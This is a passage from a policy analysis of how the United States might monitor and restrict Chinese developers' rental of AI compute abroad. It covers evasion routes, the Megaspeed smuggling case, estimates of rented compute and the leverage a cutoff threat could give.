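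Journalists, not officials, uncovered the rentals by Shenzhen University and INF Tech. Intelligence agencies would keep their successes secret, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that they have none. But the Treasury has published cases from its secret program on bank payments and let outsiders review it. Nobody has done anything similar for compute, so outsiders who rely on the intelligence argument are largely taking it on trust.

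Renters who expect surveillance also choose which work to expose. A Chinese company could train a commercial chatbot on rented chips and do military work on chips at home. Heim and Egan raise the related possibility that Chinese developers send smaller jobs to foreign clouds to free their domestic chips for training. The United States would then learn most about the work its rivals cared least about hiding, and renting out US chips would free Chinese developers' own chips for work it could not see.

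The intelligence is probably most useful for estimating the scale and timing of Chinese projects. It is much less reliable for judging what the models can do or whether China's military will use them. The US government would have to compare it with what it can already learn from satellite images, company filings and published models, and no such comparison is public.

### Privacy and commercial objections

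AI developers don't want a provider or a foreign government to see their code, data and weights, which may be worth billions of dollars. Heim and Egan reply that a monitoring scheme can rely on abstract measurements that providers already have, such as chip-hours and the layout of a cluster. This answers much of the objection, but detailed readings from chips can reveal sensitive information even when nobody opens a file. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model or the text that users had typed.

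Customers may also fear that officials will use the information for commercial advantage. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition over AI gives governments strong incentives to misuse such access. They cite American surveillance powers and a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and companies to help with intelligence work. European courts have struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the agreements protected privacy too little. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which might then share some information with the US government. That would hardly work for Chinese customers, whose activities the US government most wants to know about.

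Providers object to the cost. Customer checks at banks and other financial companies cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. Heim and Egan expect compute checks to be far cheaper, because banks must check every customer and cloud providers would check only those above a high compute threshold. A government that wanted to detect clusters of INF Tech's size would have to lower that threshold and check many more customers, which would raise the cost.

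Strict monitoring could also drive customers to countries with looser rules, and American providers could respond by moving ownership of their foreign data centers to companies outside US control. Heim and Egan thought data laws and the need for nearby servers would slow such a move. But the need for nearby servers is a weaker constraint on training jobs, the rentals that matter most here, because they don't have to run near their users. Heim and colleagues propose that the United States and its allies supply advanced chips only to countries that adopt common monitoring standards. They admit this could hurt American chip companies and would work only while the allies kept their lead in hardware.

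Confidential computing is the most convincing technical answer to the fear of spying. Heim and colleagues recommend it partly because a provider can't be forced to hand over data it can't read. Confidential computing would make American clouds more attractive to foreign customers but would also remove the most valuable information a government might hope to collect from them. Agencies could still find out how many chips a Chinese company had rented and for how long, but not what it had trained a model to do.

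## How renters can escape notice

A government learns little from bills and chip readings if the customer on the contract is a front for someone else, or if the work runs where nobody reports it. Renters can rent in another company's name, go through a reseller, divide their work among several providers, or choose a provider that the US government can't question. They can also give up renting and buy smuggled chips.

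| Route | What it hides from the host state | Proposed countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed ownership | Identity | Checks on who ultimately owns and controls the customer | Investigators' time, and delays for honest customers |
| Resellers | Identity, and how much each final user rents | A duty on resellers to identify their own customers | Resellers must show their customer lists to a supplier that could poach the customers |
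| Work divided among providers | Total quantity, and with it a clue to the purpose | Privacy-preserving comparison of customers across providers | Rival providers have to cooperate without breaking antitrust law |
| Foreign provider outside the host state's reach | Identity, quantity and purpose, unless the provider cooperates | Common rules among allies, backed by control of chip supplies | Diplomatic friction and lost chip sales |
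| Smuggled chips | Identity, quantity and purpose | Prosecutions, and chips that help reveal their own diversion | Engineering work, and distrust among foreign buyers |

### Fronts and resellers

Heim and Egan expected some customers to use shell companies. They wanted providers to ask large customers to name their key staff and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. They thought this would add little work, because a US rule due in January 2024 would already make companies gather the same information. But that rule applied to companies formed or registered in the United States, so it would help little with a shell company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands.

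Even a supplier with a lot to lose can fail to spot a front company. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made nearly three million chiplets, the building blocks of AI chips, for the Chinese designer Sophgo. Sophgo ordered them as if for its own products, then passed them to Huawei, which had been under a strict US ban since 2020. TSMC then faced a possible $1 billion penalty. Unlike a chip manufacturer, a cloud provider can keep watching how a customer uses its chips, but this doesn't show who receives the finished model.

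Ownership checks also need a cutoff. The STOP Shells Act, which the committee supports, would extend export controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones, so it would not cover a front in which a blacklisted company held 49 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is broader. It requires data centers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and certain other places. That should catch more fronts, but each check takes more work.

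When a customer rents compute through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers. The November 2026 rule covers "indirect" access to compute, so an operator must also look past the reseller to its customers.

Access to American AI models is resold on a large scale. According to the committee, one Chinese wholesaler supplied login credentials to more than 70 smaller resellers. The American developer Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Work in such small pieces is easy to spread across many accounts. A cluster of several thousand linked chips is much more conspicuous, even if a reseller signs the contract.

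### Dividing the work

A developer that wants to use 10^26 operations, the threshold in Heim and Egan's scheme, could rent a fifth of that from each of five providers. It would then set off neither of the warnings Heim and Egan proposed, which come when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.

Heim and Egan propose that providers use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to find large customers they share. The method compares two providers' customer lists and reveals only the names that appear on both. Competitors that exchange customer information may violate antitrust law, so Heim and Egan also suggest that providers report to the government without seeing each other's data.

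The method finds a match only if the customer uses the same identity with both providers, so a developer with five shell companies could escape it. To prevent this, providers would have to compare beneficial owners, which would make the easy cryptographic check depend on a laborious investigation of who owns each customer. The government would also have to set the reporting threshold low enough to catch customers who split their work into many parts.

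Splitting work across data centers is more practical for inference, experiments and small models than for a single large training run, which long distances between the data centers would slow down. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that fewer than a dozen developers trained models at the largest scale, and concluded that a provider would probably notice a run of that size.

That conclusion is sound for a training run at one site. But a developer can move the weights to another provider between stages of training, so each provider may see only part of the work.

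### Leaving for another provider

A renter that switches to a foreign provider hides its identity, the amount of compute it rents and its purpose from the US government, though not from the new provider. Heim and Egan cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which was then enough for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them and only a minority held AI chips, so only some were options for these renters, but many more have since opened in Southeast Asia.

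Heim and Egan preferred to win other governments over, but would accept tougher export controls if developers moved to less regulated countries. BIS has now threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. The threat could work on a government that needs American chips and customers, but it would turn a dispute over one data center into a dispute between governments, which Washington may be reluctant to do often.

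### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the most prominent suspected case of evasion, though much about it remains uncertain. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces it to 7Road International, which registered in 2015. It was once a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, found that corporate records also connect it to past Chinese state investment through a complex web of companies.

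Megaspeed is suspected of two separate things. The first is using chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to serve customers in China remotely, which Cherney of Reuters attributes to a New York Times report. Such rentals were generally legal at the time. The second is smuggling chips into China, which was illegal. Megaspeed's ownership matters to both suspicions because a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a license to receive the chips, even if they never left Malaysia.

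Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling partly because some of its chips appear to be missing. According to press figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* alleges that far more chips, 240,000 in all, were moved to China, mostly H100s and H200s. Epoch AI assumes that most of the missing chips were newer B200s, so the accounts differ on both the number and type of chip.

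The official record contains less detail. A joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) dates the investigation to 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

On November 23, 2026, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They include Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing does not state that any diversion occurred.

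Megaspeed denies breaking export rules, although AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that it was investigating its own compliance. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of December 1. A week later, according to James Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026), the Justice Department linked the company to a multibillion-dollar scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips. The allegations are serious, but the number of chips that reached China is still in dispute.

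Megaspeed was a provider, which is awkward for Heim and Egan's rental proposal. The proposal relies on providers to identify suspicious customers, so it fails if the provider is itself the front.

### Smuggled chips as a substitute

A developer with smuggled chips has no provider to identify it, bill it or cut it off. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total compute and more than seven times the cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

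Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI discounts these allegations for possible errors and then scales them up, because most smuggling probably goes undetected. If authorities and journalists find a quarter of it, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, each known chip stands for four. This method gives a median of about 530,000.
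- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000.

A simulation repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs, and Epoch AI combines the two sets of results. The results overlap, which is reassuring, but the two sets are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 is not fully independent either, because it and Epoch AI's count of sellers both draw on earlier work by CNAS.

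Two cases also make up almost 90 percent of the known chips. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. The other case accounts for 141,000 and involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse one of its founders of a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China, and he has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The indictment describes only $510 million worth of servers as definitely having arrived. Smuggling is large-scale under any interpretation, but the median is only a rough estimate.

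Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and many sellers offer only dozens or hundreds at a time. It is hard to build a large linked cluster that way, but not impossible for a well-funded company. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, and press reports put the number at several thousand.

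The House committee wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include security mechanisms that help detect diversion. Nvidia would have to build these mechanisms and protect them from tampering, and foreign customers might not trust a chip that reveals information about its owner. The same US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of which chips it had used, so a mechanism its owner could switch off would achieve little.

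### Whether BIS can keep up

The committee considers export enforcement under-resourced. It argues that investigators usually start after the chips have moved, that criminal violations are very hard to prove, and that legal caps on civil fines leave companies little reason to check their customers carefully. Inspections can also fail. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants deceived auditors with dummy servers and false documents.

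In defense of their record, the Justice and Commerce Departments report charges against 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration. These figures are evidence of more enforcement, but they don't measure what share of smuggling the government stops.

Megaspeed's case suggests that enforcement depends on political decisions as well as staff and money. BIS listed the company 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, and did so during a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the commerce secretary for the delay, while President Trump said the secretary was being careful not to upset China.

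### Who stays on the monitored route

Evasion does not make monitoring useless, because the largest training runs are hard to hide. But a provider can report only on the customers it has, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to go elsewhere. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this selection problem. Suppose a rival country has 100 large AI projects, and the host state's monitoring detects every project that uses a monitored provider:

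| Type of project | Total | On monitored providers | Share the host state sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 80 | 60 | 75 percent |
| Military | 20 | 2 | 10 percent |
| All | 100 | 62 | 62 percent |

The government sees 62 projects, which is most of the total, but only 2 of those 62 are military. If it assumed the projects it sees were typical, it would conclude that about 3 percent of the country's projects were military, when the true figure is 20 percent. Better technology for classifying jobs would not help, because the monitoring in this example is already perfect.

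The government would learn more by closing the other routes. If a crackdown on smuggling pushed five more military projects onto monitored providers, the government would see seven of the 20. Even if monitoring missed one in ten of the projects on those providers, the government would still see about six. Stricter checks on renters could instead drive away the two military projects it could already see.

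Bank customers faced a similar choice in 2006, when newspapers revealed the Treasury's access to SWIFT: they could keep using a monitored system or move money another way. The program kept producing leads, probably in part because the other ways were slow or risky. Compute renters have better alternatives, at least until chip controls and smuggling cases make them scarce.

A government can partly correct for selection if it knows how many chips exist. It can subtract the chips it can locate from the number Nvidia has sold, much as comparing imports with inspections raised suspicions about Megaspeed. The remainder puts an upper limit on hidden computing but doesn't identify the users or their purpose. The absence of a military project from providers' records is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

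## How much capability rented compute transfers

A government that allows rivals to rent compute gains information and leverage, but it also helps them build better models. Heim and Egan assume that it helps them only a little. How much it helps depends on how much compute the rivals rent, whether they could have replaced it, and what they still have when the rental ends.

### What a renter keeps

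A renter that loses access to chips keeps most of what it made with them, most clearly the model weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would fit on one large hard drive. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, possibly for training. Even if K3 was trained on those chips, it would work just as well after Moonshot lost access to them.

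Renters also keep their research results. Developers run many experiments before a big training job, and they learn from the failures too. ChinaTalk's analysis of Chinese demand for compute allows about 50 million H100-equivalent hours a year for such work nationwide, roughly the annual capacity of INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta. Engineers keep the experience of running thousands of chips at once, although some of it applies only to Nvidia's hardware and software.

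The renter also keeps any money it has earned from the model and may continue to earn more. Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their clouds and wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue. Under such a deal, American companies would run the model on their own chips and pay Moonshot for it.

### Why the timing of a cutoff matters

A company that lost its rented chips could no longer run its model on them. It could move the weights to other chips, if it could find enough. Moonshot had a similar shortage, though nobody had cut it off. Within three days of K3's release, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had too few chips to meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

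| When access ends | What the developer keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Its older models and research | The new model, unless it finds other chips |
| Partway through training | The last saved copy of the weights, if it has downloaded one | Time, and perhaps the chance to finish on equally good chips |
| Just after training | The finished model | The chips it needs to serve users and train the next model |
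| A year after training | An aging model, and the revenue and research from it | The chips for its current users and projects |

A government that wants to stop a particular model therefore has to act before the developer finishes training it. But usually nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The early warning Heim and Egan hoped to get from American models may also come too late, because Chinese developers only a few months behind could already be training a similar model.

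Renters can also act before a cutoff they expect. On November 12, 2026, four days before Washington announced its new rule, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Chinese companies were trying to reserve chips abroad because they expected tighter restrictions. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering it. Four days is too short to train a large model, but with several months' warning, a company could move a training run earlier and keep the weights after losing access.

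### How much compute Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would answer. Analysts therefore have to rely on press reports, company filings and tender documents. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up four sources of compute, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
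|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

For the rented chips, ChinaTalk set a range for each known project. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is public. ChinaTalk set further ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A simulation based on these ranges gave a middle result of 1,026,000. The multiplier has to be largely guesswork, so the estimate is much less precise than it looks.

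King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. King subtracts what the leading American AI developers use, which leaves 11 million, and ends up with about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies could be using that much only if they were almost the only customers.

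King's lower bound, based on publicly known rentals, is 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. The bound could be too high if some of the reported clusters aren't running yet. ChinaTalk's range starts slightly lower, at 600,000.

ChinaTalk also tried to check its total by estimating how much compute China needs:

1. Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy with inference at any moment.
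2. If chips installed for inference are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. This figure builds on what DeepSeek disclosed about one model, which ChinaTalk raised by half because it suspects underreporting. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, they need another 128,000 chips.
4. Together that makes about 558,000. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has are working at any moment, and 558,000 divided by 0.2 is 2.8 million.

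The match with the first estimate is weaker evidence than it seems. The last step appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The working chips would be the 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training, and dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million. Even with ChinaTalk's method, the total ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million as that percentage varies from 30 to 10 percent. The method also can't confirm how much of the compute is rented.

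### How much renting adds

ChinaTalk counts about 1,816,000 H100-equivalents owned by Chinese companies, including smuggled chips. The 1,026,000 they rent add about 56 percent to what they own but make up 36 percent of the combined total, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless its base is stated.

King's percentages are higher, probably because King counts less compute as China's own. King says rentals could be raising China's compute by "over 60%", or by at least 80 percent if ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents is right. If 670,000 is a 60 percent increase, the starting amount is about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar amount for legal imports and Chinese-made chips together. It describes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases as roughly a quarter of that total, which would make the total 1.1 to 1.2 million.

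| What counts as China's own compute | Amount | Increase from renting 670,000 | Increase from renting 1,026,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and Chinese-made chips, from Epoch AI's figures | about 1.15 million | 58 percent | 89 percent |
| Legal and Chinese-made chips, from ChinaTalk's figures | 1.36 million | 49 percent | 75 percent |
| The same plus smuggled chips, from ChinaTalk's figures | 1.82 million | 37 percent | 56 percent |
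| The same plus smuggled chips, from Epoch AI's figures | about 2 million | 34 percent | 51 percent |

Chinese developers can also use smuggled chips, so the last two rows better measure what renting adds. On these figures, renting increases their compute by between a third and a little over half.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rentals make up 23 percent of China's total compute in 2026 and could reach 32 percent by 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). At those shares, renting adds about 30 percent to the compute China owns in 2026 and would add about 47 percent by 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia.

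Statistics based on where chips are located miss these rentals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. A chip in Johor counts as Malaysian even if only ByteDance uses it.

### How useful rented chips are

Latency, the delay before data arrives, probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using most of this compute for large-scale training. ChinaTalk thinks it probably does, but a reader disputed this in a comment on the article. Latency matters a great deal between the chips in a training cluster, but those chips sit close together. An engineer in Beijing loses almost nothing by waiting a fraction of a second longer for a reply from Johor. Alibaba and ByteDance already train models abroad, and Tom's Hardware reports that they aim to match Western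 developers' models.

The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. These rules affect some computing jobs more than others. A Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on public text, then bring the weights back to China and refine them there with data from its Chinese users. The second stage would require domestic chips, but far fewer than the first stage would.

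Renters also have less control than owners. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese renters of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, to get limited allocations, sometimes wait in queues and have little freedom to customize the machines. But it adds that those who can rent enough chips may train their models "without much hassle".

Totals in H100-equivalents understate how much rentals matter for training, because they treat many weak chips as equal to a few strong ones, and developers want their strongest chips for training. Much of the rented compute in Southeast Asia is Nvidia's newest generation, while Garcia Herrero puts leading chips from Huawei and Cambricon 55 to 75 percent below an H100. Smuggled chips may be powerful, but Nvidia won't service them. Rentals therefore probably make up a larger share of the compute China can use to train its best models than of its compute overall. Garcia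 Herrero also expects the new American restrictions to reduce mainly China's training capacity.

### What renters would have obtained anyway

These figures overstate the effect of renting because some renters would otherwise have bought smuggled chips, used more Chinese-made chips or imported Nvidia's H200 legally. Washington reportedly limits H200 licenses to 75,000 chips per customer, according to King. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so one full license could replace most of the computing power of the 36,000-chip cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia. But Beijing had not approved the imports as of June 2026, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026).

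Companies may also be able to rent banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on a deal for 32 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, about a ninth as many as INF Tech rented in Jakarta. One deal of this size could not replace a large foreign cluster.

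The effect of losing rented compute depends heavily on how much of it renters could replace. If they lost all 1,026,000 rented H100-equivalents and replaced none, the Chinese total would fall by 36 percent. It would fall by 27 percent if they replaced a quarter and by 18 percent if they replaced half. These replacement rates are illustrative, and the real rate probably rises over time as companies find new suppliers.

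The chips that Chinese developers give up also go to other customers. Asian data centers began approaching American customers after the November rule, and the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Other causes may have contributed to the drop. But if American developers rent those chips, a ban will help them as well as slow their Chinese competitors.

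### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Moonshot usually has a major release every six months, but expects to take a year or longer between releases if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct evidence of what a Chinese developer gains from renting compute, though it is a forecast about one company.

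If the interval between releases did double, each model would fall further behind the old schedule, with the first arriving six months late and the second a year late. The loss in capability could be smaller than these delays suggest, since researchers would have longer to improve each model. Moonshot might also find other chips after the first delay.

The same report shows how hard it is to separate the effect of losing rented compute from other causes of delay. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed that date. One source blamed this partly on American companies' measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the new restrictions on compute could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

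Developers can sometimes make up for missing compute with better methods. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times that size. If so, losing compute would set Z.AI back less than one would expect from chip counts. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is more pessimistic about Chinese developers, but it attributes their difficulties to the measures against distillation as well as the new rule.

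Chinese AI companies were short of compute even before the rule. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. An extra third or half of their compute therefore helps these companies a lot. This is hard to reconcile with Heim and Egan's assumption that the United States gives away little by renting, unless the intelligence and leverage it gets in return are very valuable.

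### Military use

Supporters of a ban worry most about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. That is evidence of demand, but not all state-linked organizations do military work, and the entities that sought access did not necessarily get it.

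The PLA clearly wants AI. Bresnick draws on a CSET study of thousands of public PLA procurement documents, which include requests for drone swarms that coordinate attacks, software that helps commanders make decisions, and algorithms for targeting satellites. Many of the requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which Bresnick takes as a sign that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply to see what works. A request doesn't show that a system was delivered or that it works.

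According to Bresnick, American chips can help the PLA in two ways. The PLA can obtain the chips itself, probably through distributors in other countries. AsiaOne reports that a university with close PLA ties bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist. The PLA can also adopt a model that a Chinese company has trained on American chips. DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware and appears repeatedly in the procurement documents.

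Rentals contribute mainly in the second way. The university bought its chips, and Bresnick does not say whether DeepSeek's were rented. None of this evidence traces a model from a rented cluster to a Chinese weapon. The concern is still reasonable, because a commercial model can also summarize intelligence reports or write software for an army. If the developer publishes the weights, the PLA can download them without contacting the provider, and no check on the provider's customers would reveal it.

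Restrictions would also affect some military uses more than others. Bresnick notes that several, especially in image recognition, don't necessarily need advanced chips. Tan thinks cloud compute is good enough for training leading models and analyzing intelligence, but that autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions still require chips on hand. The PLA could therefore train its models on rented chips in peacetime and run them on its own chips in a war, so it would already have the models by the time Washington had its strongest reason to cut off access.

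## What the threat of a cutoff can achieve

Losing rented compute would slow Chinese developers, but that alone would not make them do anything Washington wants. Leverage is the ability to change a rival's conduct. A government can hurt a rival badly and still have little leverage over it, as the United States found when it got Iran's banks disconnected from SWIFT a second time in 2018.

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) distinguishes three purposes of economic pressure: signaling disapproval, weakening a rival by denying it technology or money, and coercing it into changing a policy. American chip controls have mostly served to weaken China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike weakening a rival, coercing one requires making a demand.

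Weakening China and coercing it require opposite policies. Fishman's example is a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. To deter an invasion, the United States should let China become more dependent on American technology and keep the threat of withdrawal in reserve. To make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should withdraw the technology now, because a cutoff would achieve little once a short war had begun. The case for renting compute depends on coercion working. RAND's commentary stresses that a provider can shut off access at any stage, but this shows only that the provider can cause harm, not that the threat would change China's behavior.

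### When a renter would comply

A threat is likely to change a renter's conduct if the renter would lose a lot, believes the host state will act, knows what it has to do, and expects to keep its access if it does it. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions fit together. The renter complies if

cost of complying < probability of cutoff × (value of rented compute − value of best replacement)

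Suppose a company's rented cluster is worth $1 billion to it, and the best replacement it could find is worth $400 million. A cutoff would cost it $600 million. If it sees a 50 percent chance of a cutoff, its expected loss is $300 million, so it would accept a demand that costs $200 million but refuse one that costs $400 million. The host state's leverage shrinks as the replacement gets better:

| Value of best replacement | Loss from a cutoff | Highest cost the renter would accept to avoid a 50 percent risk |
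|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $800 million | $400 million |
| $400 million | $600 million | $300 million |
| $600 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| $800 million | $200 million | $100 million |

The formula assumes that a renter who complies is safe. If the company sees a 30 percent chance of losing access even after it complies, complying lowers its risk by only 20 percentage points. For a possible loss of $600 million, the most it would pay to comply falls from $300 million to $120 million. Chinese companies have reason to worry about this. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and then allowed them again within months, for reasons that had little to do with how any customer behaved. A vague demand has a similar effect, because the renter can't tell whether it has done enough.

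A cutoff may do the target little harm even when the supplier has a large market share. Fishman notes that the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China in January 2020. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so China's dominance gave it no lasting power. Advanced chips are far harder to replace. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market in November 2026. At that month's rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour, renting an eight-chip server around the clock costs about $504,000 a year. The $3.4 million would therefore cover nearly seven years of rent, and a buyer would also have to pay for electricity and a building.

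The cost of moving to another provider matters less. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), reports that fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers switch providers each year. But many of those customers run their whole business on one provider's software. A developer that rents bare chips to train a model can move more easily, if it can find chips elsewhere.

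The calculation also treats the renter as free to decide for itself, but a Chinese company has to consider Beijing too. If the Chinese government forbade it to comply, complying could hurt the company more than anything Washington could threaten.

Pressure on a company can still get results. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American components, including Qualcomm's chips. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Fishman recounts that it survived only because Xi Jinping personally asked President Trump for a reprieve. Under its settlement with the Commerce Department, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its leadership and accepted compliance monitors the department selected. This case met all the conditions because ZTE had no replacement for the parts, the cutoff had already happened, and the company knew what it had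 to do to get its supplies back. None of the demands concerned Chinese government policy. Today's AI developers have more alternatives than ZTE had, and a demand about military AI would concern Beijing much more than a fine did.

### Threats and intelligence

A host state that cuts off a customer also stops learning about it. If Oracle ended its contract with ByteDance, American agencies could no longer learn from Oracle how many chips ByteDance was using. ByteDance would carry on with other chips, perhaps at a company that those agencies can't question. A threat that works avoids this problem because the government never has to carry it out.

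A government may have to reveal what it knows to make a specific threat. If American agencies learned from a provider's records that a customer was training a model for the Chinese military, and Washington demanded that the customer stop, the customer would suspect the provider, and so would other Chinese customers. The agencies might prefer to say nothing and keep watching, but then the intelligence would produce no leverage.

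Monitoring can also weaken a later threat. If a renter moves half its work to a provider outside American reach because it dislikes being watched, the host state can no longer monitor that half or cut it off. In the example above, the most the renter would accept to avoid a cutoff could fall from $300 million to about $150 million.

A government can reduce this conflict by refusing only a few customers and monitoring the rest, as long as the rest don't get scared and leave. It might even push customers toward places where it can see more. Tan expects that if Washington restricted only foreign data centers, Chinese companies would consider renting inside the United States, where American surveillance law is strongest. Tan treats this as a reason to close both routes at once. An intelligence agency might instead prefer to leave the American route open, though a company that went abroad to avoid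 surveillance would be unlikely to use it.

### Whether the lever works only once

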